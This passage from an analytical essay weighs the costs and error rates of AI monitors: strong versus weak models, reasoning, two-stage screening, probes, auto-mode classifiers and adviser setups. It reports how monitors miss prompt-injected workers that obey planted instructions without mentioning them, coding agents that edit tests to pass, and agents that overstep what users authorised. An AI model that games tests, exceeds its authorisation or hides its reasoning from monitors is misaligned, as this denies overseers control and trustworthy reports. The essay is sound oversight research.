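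Whether the strong monitor is worth buying depends largely on the cost of investigating an alarm. At the prices given earlier, reading 10,000 transcripts of 60,000 tokens and writing 1,000 tokens about each costs $65 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $5,200 with Claude Fable 5.2. If those two models had the error rates in the table, Fable would raise 494 fewer alarms. Even if its extra catches were worth nothing, the savings on investigations would cover the price difference once each alarm cost more than about $10.40 to investigate, or roughly eight minutes of an engineer who costs $75 an hour. If investigations were free, each extra catch would cost about $1,000.

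The example assumes optimistic error rates for both monitors. At the rates Gemini 2.5 Flash had on AutoMonitor-Bench when it gave only a verdict, it would catch 17 of the 20 bad transcripts and raise about 3,600 false alarms. The benchmark may overstate the false alarms, because many of its harmless responses answer requests designed to elicit misbehavior, and ordinary transcripts should look less suspicious.

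### More reasoning from the same monitor

Letting a monitor reason for longer is the obvious alternative to using a bigger model. In AutoMonitor-Bench, the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering missed considerably fewer bad cases than the version that answers directly. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But two DeepSeek models, one of them built for reasoning, had similar miss rates.

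Reasoning may make a monitor worse when a company can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models on recognising unsafe text and spotting answers that their source documents don't support. The models generally got more cases right when they reasoned. A developer can reduce false alarms by acting only when the monitor is confident enough that something is wrong. But when the confidence threshold was high enough that only 1% of harmless cases set off an alarm, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to recognise unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning.

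Applied to the 10,000 transcripts, those rates give the following results.

| Llama 3 8B monitor | Bad transcripts caught (of 20) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, normal threshold | 15 | 1,527 |
| Reasoning, strict threshold | 3 | 100 |
| No reasoning, strict threshold | 8 | 100 |

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As a model reasons, its confidence in one answer or the other grows. In one case, it first gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99%. A stricter threshold can't remove a mistake like that, because the model's confidence is as high as when it is correct. Without reasoning, the same model made more mistakes but with less confidence.

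Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning largely solved the problem for the models tested. On one set of medical questions, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning, 26.6% without and 79.2% with the average. So reasoning can also help at a strict threshold, at least where the model rarely raises false alarms to begin with. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked badly, and for several sets of texts it caught nothing at that threshold. Using the probabilities of the model's output tokens to measure confidence worked better, though not every provider makes them available.

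These were small models judging short texts, and a monitor may need to reason just to follow what happened in a long transcript. Still, a developer whose engineers can investigate 100 alarms should compare monitors when each raises 100 alarms, since the one with the higher overall accuracy could do worse at that number.

### Evidence that the monitor misreads

A monitor can miss misconduct because it misreads the evidence in the transcript or because the transcript contains no evidence. A stronger model can help only in the first case. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two cases apart.

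Jia and colleagues used small Qwen3 models as workers in simulated office and banking jobs. Each worker came across a planted instruction from an outsider, such as one to send money to the outsider's account. They reran the worker several times from the moment it read the instruction, and it often obeyed in some runs and refused in others. They then cut off its written reasoning at 30%, 50% or 70% of its length and had the worker continue four times from each cut. If all four continuations obey, the reasoning before the cut has in effect determined the outcome. The continuations' accuracy in predicting what the original run did is a ceiling for any monitor that reads the same text.

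The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter worker on banking jobs. The score is the chance that a monitor ranks a run that obeyed above one that refused, when both started from the same point. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
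| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Across all the jobs tested, the two weak monitors were 0.09 to 0.28 below the ceiling, and the shortfall was statistically clear in all 15 comparisons. The three strong monitors were 0.03 to 0.17 below it, with a statistically clear shortfall in 3 of 18 comparisons. Each setting had only 32 to 39 starting points, so the comparisons may have missed some of the strong monitors' real shortfalls.

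One of the strong monitors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning, is a weak monitor with reasoning switched on. Reasoning gained it between 0.11 and 0.21 on the banking jobs, where it did about as well as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The non-reasoning version also improved with a much smaller change. When Jia and colleagues asked it to say in a sentence or two, before giving its verdict, which tool the worker would use next, its distance from the ceiling shrank from between 0.22 and 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.11.

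Most of the runs that the weak monitors missed had visible signs of the attack in the transcript. Halfway through the reasoning on banking jobs, the worker was already certain to obey the planted instruction in 33 runs. Both weak monitors gave low scores to 9 of these, although the worker had discussed the instruction in 7 of the 9. In one, the worker wondered whether the attacker's account number was a typing error. Both weak monitors gave this run the lowest possible score, while all three strong monitors flagged it.

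Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide misreading into two further errors. The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts what the worker will do from what it has written. The *elicitation error* measures how badly it recognises misconduct even when it knows what the worker does. They prove that

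$$\text{accuracy lost} \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}$$

where the loss is relative to an ideal monitor reading the same text. A stronger model, longer reasoning or better instructions should reduce the elicitation error. To reduce the information gap, a developer needs a monitor that understands this particular worker, perhaps through training on its past transcripts. A copy of the worker has no information gap at all, but it is also the monitor most likely to share the worker's mistakes.

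Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with today's models. The results for GPT-4o only partly support this. GPT-4o read the workers' reasoning poorly even though Jia and colleagues had given it the planted instruction, which points to an information gap. When they instead showed it the worker's next actions without the instruction, it couldn't distinguish planted actions from requested ones, which is elicitation error. With both the actions and the instruction, it scored within 0.06 of the ceiling. A developer could have fixed this weak monitor without replacing it, but only if they knew the attacker's goal in advance.

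### Evidence that isn't in the transcript

The strong monitors' misses were different in that the worker often hadn't mentioned the planted instruction. Both strong monitors gave low scores to 6 banking runs that were already certain to obey after 30% of the reasoning, and in 3 of them the worker hadn't mentioned the instruction. The same was true of 6 of the 9 such runs on office-chat jobs. In one banking run, the worker looked for last month's bill, decided that the user's message was unclear and then changed the account password, following the planted instruction. Halfway through, its reasoning contained nothing about a password, and every monitor that read it gave it a score near zero.

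Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this property coverage, meaning whether the written reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They found high coverage in several frontier models on difficult problems, and the difficulty probably matters. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) altered steps in models' written reasoning. On problems too long for the models to solve without writing out the steps, the answer followed the altered text, and more consistently in larger models, up to 14 billion parameters. A worker can decide to change a password without writing anything down, because that decision takes no working out.

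Jia and colleagues supplied the missing evidence by having the worker continue from where it was in a simulation and showing a judge what it did next. With GPT-5 as the judge, scores came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the ceiling. In the comparisons where both methods ran, Claude Opus 4.8 fell short of the ceiling by an average of 0.09 when it read the reasoning and 0.02 when it read the simulated actions. But every check requires several extra runs of the worker and a safe copy of the systems it uses. Waiting for the worker's actual tool calls requires neither, and GPT-5 and Claude scored 0.97 to 1.00 when they judged those. This gives no advance warning, but it is enough if the software can hold a call until the monitor has answered.

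For some faults, even the finished transcript contains no evidence. *The Oversight Gap* used the example of an assistant that serves many customers and may give one of them another's data. Someone else's delivery address looks just like the right one. If clean and bad transcripts are equally likely, the best accuracy that any monitor can reach is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,TV$$

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if clean and bad transcripts look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. At 0, every monitor is guessing, whatever it costs. The experiment gave monitors extra evidence, a rule for comparing it with the transcript, or both, and measured their average accuracy.

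| What the monitor had | No rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with another customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct answer from the records | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run, and its imagined result matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The evidence was also of limited use without the rule. In a separate test, the wrong answer was visibly wrong, such as a blood type where the address should be. Adding a one-sentence question about whether the value was of the right kind raised accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same question had no effect on accuracy when the transcripts were indistinguishable.

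In the billing example, a wrong rounding rule in the supervisor's instructions is a fault of this kind. Running the old and new programs on the same invoices and comparing the totals would expose the mistake, and the comparison hardly needs a language model.

A monitor can also use other transcripts as evidence. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained a trick such as editing the tests to make them pass. GPT-5.2 was the best of six monitors, scoring 0.45 when it read one transcript at a time and 0.63 when it read them in groups. The 0.63 is an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, although Deshpande and colleagues describe it as the share of tricks caught. On a set this evenly divided, a coin toss would score about 0.50. Claude Opus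 4.5 gained the most from reading in groups of ten, improving by 34 points. When it read one transcript at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the tricks. The six monitors had similar scores on single transcripts, so comparing transcripts helped more than switching from one strong model to another.

Groups of five gave most of the benefit, and the monitors did better when most of the group was harmless, as it would be in practice. The monitors also made clear misreadings, often failing to flag a trick because the user in the transcript had accepted the work or because the worker had been open about the trick.

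Long transcripts are harder to group. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at groups of ten because several models could take in only 200,000 tokens, and five of the billing team's transcripts would come to 300,000. More text doesn't always help a monitor, either. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that current monitors often do better when they see less of a worker's reasoning and actions.

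### What to buy first

A developer can find out what a monitor lacks by collecting the bad transcripts it missed in testing and having a person look for the evidence in each. Where the person can't find any, a stronger monitor would be wasted, and the money would be better spent on tests, complete logs or a second run to compare with.

When the transcript contains the evidence, the cheapest way to improve a monitor is to tell it which fault to look for or have it predict the worker's next action. The next cheapest is to let it reason, because most of a cheap monitor's cost comes from reading the transcript. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 0.85 cents to read a 60,000-token transcript and write 5,000 tokens of reasoning, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs 52 cents to read the same transcript and write a short verdict. The developer should check that reasoning still helps at the number of alarms the engineers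 can handle.

A stronger monitor is the best purchase when those repairs fail, or when each false alarm takes up a lot of an engineer's time. Having a strong model check only a weak monitor's alarms is cheaper, but it can't catch what the weak monitor missed. In *The Oversight Gap*, naming the fault still left accuracy 16 points short of perfect, and a more capable model might close some of that gap. A strong monitor may also be worth its price for catching misconduct that nobody thought to describe, since instructions and training examples cover only the known kinds. To test this, a developer can leave one kind of misconduct out of the instructions and training examples and see which monitor still catches it at the same false alarm rate.

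## A weak monitor for every case and a strong one for the few

A company can use a strong monitor without paying for it to read everything. In two-stage monitoring, a weak monitor reads every transcript and scores how suspicious it looks. Transcripts that score below a chosen threshold pass without further checks. The rest go to a strong monitor or a person, who decides whether to raise an alarm. The idea is older than language models. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) describes a system that takes expensive measurements only when cheaper ones leave a case undecided. On medical and explosives-detection data, this cut costs substantially with little loss of accuracy.

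### Both monitors have to flag it

A bad transcript sets off an alarm only if both monitors flag it. If their errors are independent, the pair's detection rate is the product of the two detection rates, and its false alarm rate is the product of the two false alarm rates. With miss rates *m* and false alarm rates *f*,

$$\text{detection} = (1-m_1)(1-m_2), \qquad \text{false alarms} = f_1 f_2$$

The second monitor never reads what the first one dropped, so it can't recover any of it.

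This example reuses the earlier 10,000 transcripts, 20 of them bad, and assumes that a weak reading costs $0.02 and a strong one $0.20. As before, the strong monitor misses 15% of bad transcripts and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. With a loose threshold, the weak monitor misses 10% of the bad transcripts and flags 20% of the harmless ones, so it passes 18 bad and 1,996 harmless transcripts to the strong monitor. The table compares this with using the strong monitor on every transcript, and with a stricter threshold at which the weak monitor misses 40% of the bad transcripts and flags 10% of the harmless ones.

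| | Strong readings | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor reads everything | 10,000 | 17.0 | 499 | $2,000 |
| Loose first stage | 2,014 | 15.3 | 100 | $603 |
| Strict first stage | 1,010 | 10.2 | 50 | $402 |

The loose version catches 1.7 fewer bad transcripts on average than strong monitoring throughout, for less than a third of the price. It also wastes much less of the engineers' time. If an alarm costs $10 to investigate, each extra bad transcript caught by strong monitoring throughout would cost about $3,200, most of it spent on false alarms.

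The strict version saves another $201 but catches five fewer, a saving of about $40 for each one missed. Even a perfect strong monitor behind it would find only 12 of the 20. A false alarm at the first stage costs 20 cents for a second reading, whereas one at the end takes up an engineer's time, so the first threshold should be loose and the second one strict.

Loosening the threshold may cost more than the example suggests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell to 7% on AutoMonitor-Bench, its false alarm rate rose to 58%. A first stage with those rates would send about 5,800 transcripts to the strong monitor and bring the total cost to roughly $1,360. That is still cheaper than using the strong monitor on every transcript, but it loses more than half of the saving.

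*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) simulated stacks of independent checks and found that each one multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio. The same rule applies to alarms. Suppose the odds that a transcript is bad start at 1 to 499. A flag from the loose first stage multiplies them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a flag from the strong monitor multiplies them by 17, bringing them to about 1 to 6.5. Roughly 13% of the alarms are then real, compared with 3% if the strong monitor works alone.

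Real monitors' errors are unlikely to be independent. This hardly affects detection, since the pair catches 17 bad transcripts if the strong monitor misses the same ones as the weak monitor, and 15 if it misses entirely different ones. It matters more for false alarms. If one monitor flags a harmless transcript, the other probably will too, and in the worst case all 499 of the strong monitor's false alarms are among the transcripts it receives. At $10 each, going from 100 to 499 false alarms would add $3,990, which is more than the whole cost of reading.

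### Which tier should hold the stronger model

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the stronger model belongs at the first check or the last. The system judges the safety of medical cases in up to three tiers. One model picks the roles that a case needs, such as nurse, physician or specialist, and another assigns them to tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether to escalate. The case moves up if any agent in the tier recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it, unless the tier above refuses. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

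With the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above, the system was almost as safe as with the strongest models everywhere. Putting weak models first and strong ones last did worse, and the reported advantage of a good arrangement was just over 2%. Removing the first tier's agents did more damage than removing any other tier's, but the first tier had three agents and the third had only one, so this partly tested the effect of removing more agents.

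The result fits the arithmetic, because a case the first tier settles wrongly goes no further. But putting the strong monitor first would cost $2,000 in the example before the second stage had read anything, so the result doesn't show that a company should do it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues call the arrangement efficient, but only compared with using strong models in every tier. They also varied the order of the models but not the threshold for escalating. A weak first tier told to escalate far more readily might have closed much of the gap.

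### The same model twice

Both stages can even use the same model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user to approve its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that takes the user's place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations, and outputs yes or no in a single token. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If the result is to block, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. The second reading takes little extra computation because nearly all of the text is already cached.

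| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a request to tidy up. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

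The extra misses may still be worth accepting. If a harmless task involves 30 checked actions and the errors are independent, the first stage alone would block at least one action in 93% of tasks. The two stages together would do so in 11%.

### Classifiers and probes

AI laboratories also use two stages to screen conversations with users for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began with a first-stage model that cost a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together the two stages therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second on everything (1/3 + 1/10), and the first stage accounted for 77% of that cost. The complete system was 5.4 times cheaper than its predecessor, but most of the saving came from a newer second-stage model and better software, which alone made it 3 times cheaper. People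 hired to break the system found serious failures about as often as before, 5 in 569,000 attempts compared with 2 in 226,000.

The first stage used most of the computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage and cut the system's computation by another factor of 8. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

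The final system refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first generation, but a table in the paper lists 0.073% for the last-generation system and 0.036% for the first two-stage version. It is therefore clearer that the probe saves compute than that it reduces refusals.

The probe also adds information, because its scores on attempted attacks were less correlated with the second-stage classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. For the conversations the probe sends on, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, so the second score doesn't simply replace the first. In tests, this average performed better than either score alone. Averaging doesn't help with conversations that the probe never sends on.

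*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies two thresholds to a probe's score to screen requests for help with cyberattacks. A request that scores below the lower threshold passes, one above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and only those in between go to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Beyond a certain share, sending more requests to the language model made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, did worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of spending.

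Their error score counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a miss, so a low score can hide many misses. On its own, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns, and Flash missed 14%. Probes can also fail badly on text unlike their training data. When trained only on short texts, a simple standard design missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones, while the chosen design missed 3%. A company should therefore test its first stage on transcripts as long as those its workers produce.

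A probe requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have. It could train a small classifier on its own logs instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a monitor that reasons from a written policy. In its technical report, OpenAI says that such monitors can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. But the small monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code missed most cases of gaming. If it were the first stage, those cases would never reach the strong monitor.

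### Choosing what the strong monitor reads

The simplest way to choose cases for the strong monitor is at random, without a weak monitor. The $603 that the two-stage monitor costs would pay for the strong monitor to read 3,014 transcripts. Those would include about 6 of the 20 bad transcripts, and the strong monitor would catch 5, a third of what the two stages catch. Random checks can have other uses, such as deterring an agent that has something to lose.

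Having the strong monitor read a sample of the dropped transcripts is a poor way to find out how much the first stage misses. The loose first stage drops 7,986 transcripts, of which 2 are bad. Strong readings of 500 of them would cost $100 and find a bad one only about a tenth of the time. A better method is to plant known bad transcripts among the real ones and count how many the first stage sends on. Aksu suggests updating each check's error rates whenever the correct answer becomes known, and relying less on a check that is getting worse.

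Another option is to choose cases for the strong monitor by risk. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) describes a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning monitor judges whether the response is safe to show. A weak model can answer the first question much more reliably than the second. Similarly, a weak monitor may be able to tell that a worker changed the payment code but not whether the change was correct.

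OpenAI also gives accounts that collect enough flags a deeper automated analysis and sometimes a human review, so several minor signs can trigger a check that none would have triggered alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's monitors consider more context for users it judges high-risk.

Choosing by risk misses harm where nobody expected it. Suppose the billing company spent its $603 on the riskiest 30% of tasks, chosen by a rule that costs nothing to apply. It would catch as many bad transcripts as the two-stage monitor only if 18 of the 20 fell within that 30%.

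The two approaches combine well, because the threshold can depend on what is at stake. If *p* is the chance that a transcript is bad and *D* the damage it would do, a strong reading in the example pays for itself when

$$0.85 \times p \times D > \$0.20 + 0.05 \times \$10$$

The left side is the average damage that the reading prevents, and the right side is the price of the reading plus the expected cost of a false alarm. If a fault would cost $100, the strong monitor should read transcripts with more than about a 0.8% chance of being bad. If it would cost $100,000, the strong monitor should read everything, since even the transcripts that the weak monitor dropped have a 1 in 4,000 chance of being bad. The calculation relies on the weak monitor's estimates of *p* being accurate. A company that doesn't trust them can send every high-stakes task to the strong monitor and use a threshold for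 the rest.

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the agents mostly asked for a human because they were confident the risk was high, and much less often because they were unsure. That is sensible if the human's job is to prevent serious harm, but it leaves confident mistakes about low-risk cases unchecked.

### What can wait for review

A strong monitor is slow, and a person is much slower. An action can run before its review if someone can still undo it once the review is done. Auto mode sorts actions this way. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project can run immediately because version control keeps the old copy. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project have to wait for review.

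For the billing team, edits to converted files could wait for review until just before release. Deleting a database, sending customer records elsewhere or running a payment would need a check first. A wrong rounding rule is easy to reverse in a draft but not after a month of invoices, so every review is due before the next irreversible step.

A worker receives the supervisor's instruction as though a user had written it, so the worker's monitor would treat an unauthorised task as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each instruction before the worker starts and can block it. After the worker finishes, the classifier checks the full history of the worker's actions, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the result.

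Making all work wait for verification reduces throughput. In *ORACLE*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2026) ran 96 coding tasks at a time and started no new ones until the whole batch had finished and gone through verification. This achieved 67% of the throughput of a system that never waited. Some of the loss came from waiting for the slowest task in each batch, so verification alone would reduce throughput by less. Their solution is to verify finished work in the background while new tasks start, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses the work before its verification is complete.

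Using two stages also shortens the average wait when actions must be checked before they run. If a quick answer takes 1 second and a reasoned one takes 10 seconds (invented figures), and 8.5% of actions need both, the average wait is 1.85 seconds, compared with 10 seconds if every action got a reasoned answer.

The response to an alarm also matters. OpenAI's monitors for Astra can pause a task and ask the user to review the action. In software that uses the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for a block and lets it look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it escalates to a human.

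People are an unreliable last check when they have to approve too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

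Anthropic has an interest in this result, and testers in an artificial project had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer who receives 115 alarms, 15 of them real, also has more reason to look closely than someone approving hundreds of routine commands. But the overall detection rate is still the product of her rate and the other two. If she recognises 80% of the real cases, she catches about 12 of the 15.3 that the monitors flagged.

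## Where deployed systems put their strongest models

Companies that sell AI agents have had to decide where to put their strongest models before controlled tests agreed, and they have chosen differently. Anthropic sells both a system in which a strong model directs cheaper workers and one in which a cheap worker consults a strong model. OpenAI has used its strongest model as a monitor. The companies decide what to publish, and they rarely report how the arrangement they rejected would have performed.

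### A strong lead with cheaper workers

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions that need a lot of searching. *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length from the company's June 2025 post on how the feature works. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context so that the plan isn't lost if the context fills up. The lead agent then starts three to five sub-agents at once and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task. The sub-agents search separately and send back condensed findings. Early versions delegated badly, sometimes starting 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

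A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. This must be a relative gain, since a gain of 90.2 percentage points would mean that Opus alone got nearly everything wrong. If Opus alone scored 40%, for example, the system would have scored about 76%.

The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent uses about 4 times as many as a chat, so Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* calculates that the team used about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. These figures describe Anthropic's usage in general, not the research test, so they give only a rough idea of how many extra tokens the 90.2% gain required.

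The cost depends on which model uses the tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead uses a fifth of them. At current prices for new text, a team with Claude Opus 5.5 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the workers would cost 2.25 times as much as Opus alone. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the workers, the team would cost about 18% less than Opus alone, if Haiku could do the job with the same number of tokens.

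The comparison doesn't show that the strong model belonged in the lead role. Anthropic changed the number of agents, the amount of text and the mix of models at once, and the published result doesn't include a team with a Sonnet lead and Opus workers. Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* reports Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in which token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

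Anthropic recommends teams of agents for valuable questions that split into independent searches, such as listing the board members of every technology company in the S&P 500. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's warnings that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents "are not yet great at coordinating and delegating".

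### Cognition's objection and its revision

In the same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its first principle, according to the guide *Cognition / Devin*, is that agents should share the full record of their work instead of single messages. In an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compares splitting a task to a game of telephone. In his example, two agents clone the video game Flappy Bird. If one draws the background and the other programs the bird, each has to guess what the other has already decided.

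This is the control loss Williamson described, but Yan would remove the hand-off instead of improving the person at the top. A stronger supervisor could write better instructions and a stronger worker could guess better, but neither would know everything the other had seen. Yan argues from experience and examples and doesn't offer a measured comparison.

Ten months later, in April 2026, Cognition announced that conditions had changed and that Devin now used multiple agents for a few purposes. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* describes three of them. In the first, one agent writes the code and another reviews it. In the second, a small, fast model consults a larger "smart friend" on selected problems. In the third, a manager coordinates child agents on tasks that can last a week. The first two largely respect Yan's objection, because the extra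 agent criticizes or advises while one agent still makes the changes.

Cognition's reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and 58% of those bugs are severe. That suggests the reviewer is useful, but calculating its miss rate would require knowing the total number of bugs in those pull requests.

### A cheap worker with a strong adviser

The smart friend setup reverses the arrangement in Anthropic's research system. The cheap model runs the whole task and the strong one only answers questions, like the expert in Garicano's firm. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a product version in April. Claude Haiku or Claude Sonnet does the work and calls Opus when it reaches a decision it can't settle. Opus sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never uses tools.

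According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the worker's call to the adviser contains no text. Anthropic's servers automatically send the adviser the worker's transcript, including the tool results. The adviser doesn't have to rely on the worker's summary, which could be poor, but it has to read the whole transcript.

Anthropic tested this arrangement with its 4.6 models on programming problems in nine languages. Sonnet with an Opus adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet alone reasoned before acting, while the version with an adviser had reasoning switched off and used special instructions, so some of the saving may come from turning off reasoning. Anthropic also advertises performance close to that of Opus, but the results it describes compare the pair with a cheaper model working alone.

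On BrowseComp, an Opus adviser raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. The pair cost 85% less than Sonnet alone but scored 29% lower, which implies a score of about 58% for Sonnet. Over a thousand questions, the pair would give about 168 more wrong answers than Sonnet and save the price of 850 Sonnet tasks, or about five tasks for each extra wrong answer. Sonnet is the better buy if a wrong answer costs more than those five tasks, as it easily could in a billing program.

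Anthropic now suggests Opus 5.5 as the adviser for the best balance of cost and quality, or Claude Fable 5.2 for the largest improvement. The table estimates what current models would cost on a task where the worker takes 30 rounds, ends with a 60,000-token transcript and writes 15,000 tokens. Opus reads 10,000 tokens in an early call or the full 60,000 in a final one, and writes 1,600 tokens per call, which is typical according to Anthropic. Only the worker's repeated text is cached.

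| Worker | Alone | With an early call to Opus 5.5 | With an early and a final call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.37 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.44 | $0.52 | $0.79 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.71 | | |

With both calls, Sonnet and its adviser cost more than Opus working alone, unless the advice shortens the task. Anthropic says good advice leads to fewer tool calls, particularly if the worker first calls the adviser after exploring the task but before committing to an approach. Haiku with both calls costs about half as much as Opus alone, and nearly all of that cost comes from the adviser.

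Cheap workers also consult their advisers too rarely. When Haiku 4.5 hadn't consulted its adviser by the end of its first turn, a short reminder raised its success rate by about 7 percentage points in Anthropic's tests. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly worsened Opus's performance. A strict rule to consult before changing any file raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points over the standard instructions, but a similar rule lowered it by about 4 points on web research. On tasks where workers normally first consulted the adviser in the seventh turn or later, a reminder as early as the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Developers therefore have to tune the consultation rule to both the model and the task.

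Anthropic recommends that the worker call the adviser a final time before declaring the task done, which makes the adviser a kind of checker. It is a weak safeguard against misconduct because the worker normally decides when to call and whether to follow the advice. Software can force a call with some workers, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 is the adviser, Anthropic encrypts the advice, so the customer's monitor can't read it. Claude Opus 4.8 returns readable advice, so a company that wants a complete record might reasonably prefer it.

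### Start with a strong model

*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) sets out the checklist that Anthropic's engineers use with customers. It recommends getting the agent to work on Opus or Fable first, then saving money through caching, shorter inputs and fewer rounds, and trying a cheaper model near the end. It also recommends comparing models by cost per task, not price per token. This is sensible advice, though it comes from the company that sells the more expensive models.

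The worked example is an agent that decides car insurance claims. Running on Claude Opus 5 with no cost-saving measures, it decided all ten test claims correctly at an average cost of 29 cents per claim. Lehrburger says a handful of representative tasks is enough to notice when a change makes the agent worse, but ten tasks can't show that errors are rare. An agent that gets 1% of claims wrong would pass this test about 90% of the time. At a million claims a year, the volume Lehrburger mentions, it would make 10,000 wrong decisions.

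The insurance agent escalates cases by rule. Cases with a fraud score from 3 to 5 go to a supervisor and those with a score of 6 or more go to the fraud unit, so the worker doesn't have to recognise its own limits on those cases. The billing team could likewise escalate any file that contains tax rules.

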